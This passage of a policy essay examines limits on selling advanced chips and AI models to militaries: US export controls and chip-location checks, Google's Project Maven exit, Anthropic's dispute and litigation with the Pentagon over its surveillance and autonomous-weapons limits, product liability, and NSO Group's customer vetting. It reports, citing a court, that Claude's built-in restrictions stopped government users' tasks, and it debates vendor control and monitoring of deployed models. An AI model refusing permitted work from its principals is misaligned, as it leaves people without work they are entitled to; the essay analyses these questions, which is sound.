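The United States also allows some exports of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began to judge applications case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The final recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200 chips, according to Faisal.

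Renting was the larger gap, since a Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia without importing them. BIS (2026) said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips, and Johnson links it to fears about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapon design. The security case is that a ban on shipments alone would do little if the same developers could train the same models over the internet.

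Industry lawyers object to how the rule treats existing business. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which it will accept until January 2027. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which surprised a specialist quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has long argued that blocked Chinese customers will buy from Huawei and help it catch up.

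Companies have disputed location checks mainly on technical grounds. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

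A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be beside a server in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has stolen the secret key that signs its answers.

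CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to detect a chip's move from Malaysia to China, but not a move across town. Location checks also don't show who is renting the chip, so a Malaysian data centre could pass every check while serving only Chinese customers.

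The inspection option has a simpler weakness. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text asks for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. A data centre operator that knew the date could move chips before or after the visit. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

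Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December, but its leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which passes every year. They had also agreed to attach a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had lobbied the White House in September to soften or remove the chip provisions (Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

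On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia said that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia also created a post for a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date for the software requirement, so the requirement's effect is still unknown.

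### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia offers a longer test of what happens when many countries restrict sales to one determined buyer. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned exports to Russia of chips and other parts it needs for weapons. Investigators have kept finding those parts in Russian missiles and drones. In a January 2024 report, the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts examined about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. Companies based in the countries imposing the controls made 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone made 72 per cent.

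A component in a wrecked missile doesn't prove that its maker broke the law. Russia may have bought it before the war, or distributors may have resold it several times. The same report found that Russia's imports of the most important battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the controls.

Export controls made the restricted goods more expensive for Russia. Research by the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other buyers. Russia could therefore buy little more than half as much with the same money. It spent more, so higher import values partly hide a fall in the quantity of some goods.

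The controls also seem to have caused delay. American officials told the New York Times in 2023 that Russia had to slow its production of missiles and other weapons sharply for at least six months after the invasion. Production then recovered and exceeded its earlier level. Six months with fewer missiles may have saved many lives in Ukraine, even though Russia eventually found other suppliers. But the war disrupted Russian industry in other ways, so the export controls may not have caused the whole delay.

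Smuggled chips probably also cost a Chinese AI developer more, take longer to arrive and are harder to get repaired. A delay may benefit the United States a great deal if the developer is racing American companies, but a higher price or a few months' wait may prevent much less harm if the chips run an existing model for surveillance.

### Prevention or paperwork

Public rules such as export controls can stop sales that a company would otherwise have made. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling drives to Huawei without waiting for a fine. The rule applied to all three drive makers, so obeying it should not have meant losing the customer to a competitor, but the third company didn't obey, and Huawei could still buy drives for another year. An AI developer that restricts use by contract risks losing customers to competitors from the start, because its restriction doesn't bind them.

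Export control also produces paperwork that prevents little. Name screening works well against careless criminals, but smugglers choose the names and write the end-use statements that sellers check. A seller may have a complete file on a Malaysian company that exists only to pass servers to someone else. If BIS judged sellers mainly by their files, sellers would have much more reason to collect documents than to visit the data centre.

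The number of customers a seller has screened is weak evidence of prevention. Better evidence would be how many orders the seller refused or delayed after a red flag, and whether refused buyers got the goods elsewhere. BIS can penalise a seller for an illegal shipment, but it has no comparable way to measure sales that never took place.

A similar duty could work better for hosted AI models than for chips, because the provider can see some of what a customer does after the sale. The US government has been moving away from such a duty. The Biden administration created an export classification for AI model weights in January 2025, but BIS later said it would not enforce it, and the November rule removed it. No export rule would protect the people in the Pentagon analyst's location records, because the analyst works for the government that would have to investigate the seller.

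## Holding a limit against a military customer

An AI company can't fine the Pentagon for ignoring a use restriction the way the Commerce Department can fine a company for ignoring an export rule. If the Pentagon rejects a restriction, the developer has to drop it or risk losing the Pentagon as a customer. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, and Anthropic refused to change its terms in 2026. Both times the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, but the consequences were far worse for Anthropic than for Google.

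### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage than its analysts could watch. After employees protested Google's part in the project, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It still offered to help the armed forces with other work, such as cybersecurity and training.

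Palantir took over much of the project, and Amazon and Microsoft also worked on it. Google withdrew only partly, because it let the company that replaced it run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers.

Maven then grew beyond the project the employees had objected to, into a system that combines drone video with satellite images and other intelligence and suggests targets to commanders. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Palantir's main Maven contract was worth up to $480 million that year, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. By early 2026 Maven was using Claude.

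Google's exit may have delayed the project by some months while other contractors caught up. It did not prevent software that helps choose whom to kill, which many of the protesters feared. But they had also asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and the company largely did so on Maven.

### Policies that companies changed themselves

Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Five months later it signed its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping a rule against using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. By December 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

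The companies changed these policies themselves; no court had struck them down. Putting the limit in a signed contract does not solve this problem, because a customer will rarely object when the seller offers to loosen it. A developer that wants a limit to outlast its current managers would have to give someone else, such as an independent board, the right to block changes.

Anthropic loosened its terms too. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company kept only two limits that the Pentagon would not accept, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare.

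### What Anthropic could control

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partners' platforms. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits applied throughout, and the department did not describe them as a security risk.

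Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing its use restrictions on Claude Gov. Unlike the commercial version of Claude, Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The Northern District of California found that the monitor can't block anything and that Anthropic can't see the scores or read the department's prompts. The company also can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

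If the Pentagon analyst had asked Claude Gov to map the movements of a city's residents from purchased location records, Anthropic would not have known. The model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have learned of that either. The restriction the parties fought over therefore depended on the Pentagon choosing to follow it.

### The emails

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic offered to drop everything except the two limits. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. The emails became public at the end of June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. In *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, Constantin (2026) reads them as an argument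 more about who decides how the military uses AI than about access to Claude.

Amodei based his argument largely on the model's abilities and limits. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law was out of date and also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user had intended. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

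Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". The federal court for the Northern District of California found that both sides were consistently respectful in the private exchange.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have considered this a concession, but Michael's later memo described it as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His reaction is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Anthropic could have offered a better exception by defining the emergencies in advance and asking only for a report afterwards.

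### A question about Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in an operation that reportedly used Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic later gave the court media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

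The evidence about the conversation is limited. The administrative record (the documents the government filed to justify its decision) does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

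Michael himself wrote in a memo that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless treated the episode in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) as a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered the operation. According to the court, the episode left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. If Michael was right about the terms, neither limit restricted anything in Venezuela, yet one executive's question to an integrator still damaged the department's trust. A vendor could reduce that risk by agreeing with the department on a named contact for such questions, so that officials don't hear them second-hand.

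### The ultimatum and the two designations

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The second threat conflicted with the first, because it implied that the government needed a product it was prepared to treat as a security risk.

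Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do and that others could undermine democratic values.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement late that day (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

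The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. He relied on a defence procurement law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers information technology across the government. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

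On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. That week the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Who should have the last word

Rozenshtein makes a good case for the Pentagon in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they don't choose who runs Anthropic.

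Other supporters of the government stress reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A contract can meet part of that concern by fixing the list of limits for its whole term, but the vendor could still seek new limits in the next contract.

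Anthropic's defenders answer that a supplier may choose its customers and terms, and that it knows its product's weaknesses. An aircraft maker states how much weight a wing can bear, and no air force considers that a veto. The comparison fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which is based on Claude's unreliability and which the company could lift if the model improved. It fits the surveillance limit less well, because Anthropic would object even if Claude processed location records very accurately. The company thinks the law permits too much surveillance, which is a political judgement that many people would rather leave to elected officials.

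The government also conflated the power to forbid a use with the power to switch off the model. Anthropic's terms allowed it to forbid uses, but Michael warned in his memo that the company could also disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it couldn't do this. The government's lawyers stopped relying on the claim there and argued instead that the company could build hidden changes into the next version.

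That concern is more serious, because a department that buys AI wants the newer models. But it applies to every developer, since each decides how its next model will behave. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it. A contract could also give the Pentagon the right to keep using the approved version while the parties argue about a new one.

Rozenshtein thinks the two sides' basic claims are compatible, because Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another vendor. He adds that a future president should be free to drop xAI if it refused to support civil rights enforcement. Amodei had offered an orderly departure, and the California judge agreed that the department could choose any vendor. The lawsuits were therefore about the penalty, and neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits.

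### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company on 25 September.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 | The exclusion under the 2018 Act |
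| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, and it mattered | Harmless, if it was an error |
| Outcome | Set aside | Upheld |

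The statutes explain part of the difference. Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern that foreign enemies would tamper with military technology, and it is hard to call an American company that states its terms openly an "adversary." The 2018 Act has broader wording. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

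The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act to mean arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant a function. They reasoned that because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, it controls Claude's design in a way that denies users some functions, which is enough to create a supply chain risk. They accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

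In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson interpreted the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" by looking at the words before it, which refer to people who may "sabotage" a product or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the phrase covers the same kind of deceptive, hostile act, and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's records of the threats it had in mind also count against the dictionary meanings the majority used.

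The majority's definition is broad enough to cover a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports, since that company also controls a product so as to deny a function. As further safeguards, the Act requires the head of an agency to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority applied the second requirement leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

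The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had not spoken publicly about its refusal. Lin found no sign of distrust in the record until the dispute became public. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and had later worked with it on its Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do with a company they suspected of sabotage.

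The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. That view has some support, because the refusal came first and the department had told Anthropic what would follow. But the government conceded in California that accepting the term would not have removed the risk, because Anthropic could still have altered a future model. That concession makes it harder to explain the designation by the refusal alone.

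The courts also drew different conclusions about Claude's refusals. The D.C. Circuit wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". The incident the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. The incident is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

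Advance notice mattered to Lin because the department had misunderstood how the technology worked. If officials had shown Anthropic the memo first, the company could have explained that it had no access to a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit thought the department had corrected any error by sending its evidence on 19 March and considering Anthropic's reply. The exclusion had been in force for three months by the time Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

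### The effect on other vendors

CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government use the 2018 Act as a bargaining tool. Henderson made a similar point, that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

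This reading should concern OpenAI, which claims full discretion over a safety stack that can block the department's requests. Blocking requests is a way of controlling a product to deny a function, and unlike Anthropic's limit on Claude Gov, it works in real time. The department has shown no sign of designating OpenAI, but if it ever objects strongly enough to what the company's classifiers block, its lawyers will have a precedent to cite.

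A drafter can lower this risk by describing every built-in restriction in the contract and having the customer acknowledge each one as a product specification. The department would then find it harder to argue that a restriction was an unforeseen danger, or that it had no less intrusive option than exclusion. But the majority did not require deception, so disclosure alone would not protect the vendor.

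### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic challenges the reading of the statute, the finding that the missing notice was harmless, the due process ruling and the conclusion that Hegseth had not retaliated. It also complains that it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive.

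The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling should help the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

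For now both rulings apply. Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the bar on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. A defence contractor should be safe using Claude to write marketing copy, but may not be safe using it to write code for a weapons system. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company might drop them even where the law doesn't require it.

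### What the refusal cost

Google lost a contract reportedly worth about $9 million at the start, and the government did not punish it for leaving. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and put the possible loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic's estimate to the court was a forecast that assumed all the measures would stand, but Lin had blocked them since March.

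The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Anthropic also gained customers from the dispute, but nobody has published a figure comparing these gains with the losses.

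The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described what Anthropic stood to lose as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get a ruling. Other companies can see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal, so the designation may discourage them from seeking similar limits whatever the courts finally decide.

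### How long replacement took

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's 180 days ended in early September. On 27 August, Lin still referred to a version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" there. Reports conflicted on whether Claude had left Maven by October.

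Some military systems needed about six months or more to change models, although OpenAI had signed its agreement on the first night. A new model has to pass security testing and evaluation before anyone can use it on a classified network, and an integrator has to check that its own software still works with the new model. The administration also had other models available. By February, according to Rozenshtein, it had already deployed xAI's Grok across classified Pentagon networks.

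The department kept Claude during this six-month delay, and Hegseth required Anthropic to continue supplying it through the transition. In April, news reports cited by the Northern District of California indicated that the NSA, which is part of the department, had started using Anthropic's Mythos. If the NSA accepted Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance, one of the agencies best able to conduct such surveillance agreed to a limit that the department had rejected.

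### Whether the refusal prevented either use

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal stopped an act of mass surveillance or an autonomous attack. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was wrong, Anthropic could not have seen such uses while the department was using Claude, and it can't see them now that the department is moving to other models.

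Once the analyst with the location records has another company's model, Anthropic's limit no longer applies. Rozenshtein predicted in February that the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else.

He was only partly right, because the replacement came with some limits. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within days OpenAI had obtained its March amendment and the assurance about the NSA, which it would have had much less reason to seek if Anthropic had quietly signed. Before the amendment, Amodei had dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a news report in the court record.

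The Pentagon's willingness to sign the amendment suggests that it could accept written limits on the two subjects if it kept the power to interpret them. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests this, since he thought a deal with Anthropic was close even after the designation. If so, Anthropic might have obtained wording similar to OpenAI's by giving up its claim to decide what the words meant. Its limit would then have stayed in the contract, but with the weaknesses Tillipman found in OpenAI's.

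### Congress and the two limits

In February, Rozenshtein wrote that Congress had created some reporting requirements for military AI but no substantive rules on which applications the military may pursue. No law enacted since appears to impose either of Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon. The annual defence bill, the usual place for such rules, was still before Congress on 4 December.

A statute would do several things that Anthropic could not. It could forbid the department from using any company's model to build profiles of Americans from data bought in bulk, so the department could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers. It would also bind the next administration and the next chief executive, and no official could treat a vendor's compliance with it as sabotage. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could also specify what companies must build into the systems they sell to the military,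 and require reports on how the military uses them.

Legislation might also permit more than Anthropic would like. Rozenshtein notes that analysing publicly available information could help intelligence agencies find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. Congress could allow agencies to use purchased location records with only a supervisor's approval. A developer that still objected would be refusing a use that legislators had specifically considered and allowed, which would make the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes much stronger.

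## Who carries responsibility when a restricted model contributes to harm

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US forces were choosing targets that day with Maven, which used Claude. Amodei later said the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies. If he is right, the Pentagon complied with Anthropic's restrictions, but this did not prevent the deaths.

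When a restricted model contributes to harm, legal liability, moral responsibility and public blame are separate questions. People are legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay. Their moral responsibility depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have prevented. Public blame falls on whoever people think is at fault, rightly or not.

A use restriction affects the seller's legal liability, moral responsibility and public defense differently. It may have little effect on a lawsuit, because a victim who never signed the contract isn't bound by it. It excuses the seller morally only if the seller had good reason to expect the customer to obey. But it always lets the seller say publicly either that the customer broke the rules or that nobody did.

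### What a contract can shift

Suppose the Pentagon analyst's work on purchased location records leads officers to detain the wrong man, and he sues everyone involved. The developer's contract probably disclaims any promise of accurate results and caps damages. These terms limit claims by the customer who agreed to them, but they generally don't bar a claim by the detained man. He would still have to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care and that its carelessness caused his detention.

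The developer could reply that the customer misused the model. In US product liability law, a seller may be liable for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, and a written ban on surveillance is good evidence that the developer foresaw it. A ban that the developer never tried to enforce could therefore hurt its case. Courts are still working out when to treat an AI model as a product.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. It changes who finally pays but doesn't reduce what the victim can claim. Meta's Llama licence requires users to indemnify Meta, but a developer will rarely get an indemnity from a US agency. Federal law forbids officials to promise open-ended sums that Congress has not provided, and a standard procurement clause makes such promises in a vendor's licence unenforceable. A 1958 law lets the government make an exception for unusually hazardous defence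 work. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the defences that courts allow military suppliers.

### The government contractor defence

In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out when a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

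A standard commercial model fits the first condition poorly because the Pentagon did not specify its design. A model built to a government specification would fit better. If the Pentagon had approved a detailed requirement for "minimal refusal rates", the phrase in the disputed OpenAI document, the developer might be better protected from lawsuits over that model than over its ordinary product, even though the model had fewer safeguards.

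A use restriction can help a developer meet its duty to warn. A clause that forbids autonomous attacks and records Amodei's warning that Claude was too unreliable for them would be evidence that officials knew the danger. This shifts legal risk to the government, and may also prevent harm if the officials who approve operations read the warning. But the duty covers only dangers the developer knows about, so it gives the developer little reason to find out how its model performs in the field.

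Victims of combat face a further barrier. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against in wartime, even by mistake, and extended that protection to the contractors. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

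The families in Minab would probably face the same barrier if they sued Palantir or Anthropic in an American court. Adding or removing a use restriction would hardly change their chances.

### Duties that stay where they are

A government can't use a supply contract to escape its duties under the law of war. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military.

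In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and three other academics who study military technology want governments to adapt their legal reviews of new weapons to cover systems that advise commanders as well as weapons that fire by themselves. They warn that advisory systems influence decisions in ways that are hard to audit. A state can therefore be fully responsible in law even when nobody can establish which of its officers, or which piece of software, made the mistake.

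Companies have a non-binding duty under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and should try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a customer or partner. If it has leverage, meaning it can change the other party's conduct, it should use that leverage. If it has none, it should try to gain some. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might do.

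Microsoft had leverage over the Israeli intelligence unit because it could suspend service. Anthropic could not suspend service for Claude Gov, so its leverage was that it could refuse to renew or extend its terms. When Anthropic tried this, the Pentagon excluded the company.

Under the Principles, a company has a responsibility to help provide a remedy for abuse it caused or contributed to, but not for abuse it was merely linked to. A seller therefore has an interest in describing itself as merely linked, and a clause forbidding the abuse supports that description. The description is less convincing if the seller keeps supplying a customer after receiving credible reports that the customer breached the clause.

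### NSO and the customers it vetted

NSO Group, which WhatsApp sued over the spyware Pegasus, tested this position for years. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. NSO sold it only to government agencies, under contracts that limited its use to preventing and investigating serious crime and terrorism. In 2019 the company adopted a human rights policy that it said followed the UN Guiding Principles.

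NSO described its vetting in a June 2021 transparency report. It said it had 60 customers in 40 countries, would not sell to 55 other countries, and had turned down more than $300 million of business over human rights concerns. It also said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, which cost it more than $100 million in revenue. Later, in the WhatsApp lawsuit, it said it had disconnected ten customers.

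Meanwhile, researchers kept finding Pegasus on the phones of people who were neither criminals nor terrorists. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Later targets included Mexican journalists and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected, and identified at least 180 journalists on it. NSO denied that this was a list of targets, and a number's presence did not prove an attack. But Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

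The best-documented newsroom target is El Faro, an independent outlet in El Salvador. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that someone used Pegasus against its staff at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, more often in the days before a major investigation was due to appear. NSO had adopted its human rights policy before the attacks began, and the attacks continued for several months after it published its transparency report.

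The restrictions did have some effect. In 2020 NSO learned that a customer might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers during a custody case in London. Cherie Blair, an adviser to NSO, warned one of the lawyers. The English High Court found that the ruler's agents had done the hacking, and NSO's lawyers told the court that the company had ended the customer's contract. The clause gave NSO clear grounds to cut off a rich customer, but NSO did so only after the hacking, and four years after Citizen Lab had reported the attempt to hack Mansoor in the same country.

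According to a 2021 New York Times report, NSO also cancelled its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but resumed work there the following year with the Israeli government's encouragement. NSO's claim that it rejected $300 million of business may well be true, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected governments bought spyware elsewhere.

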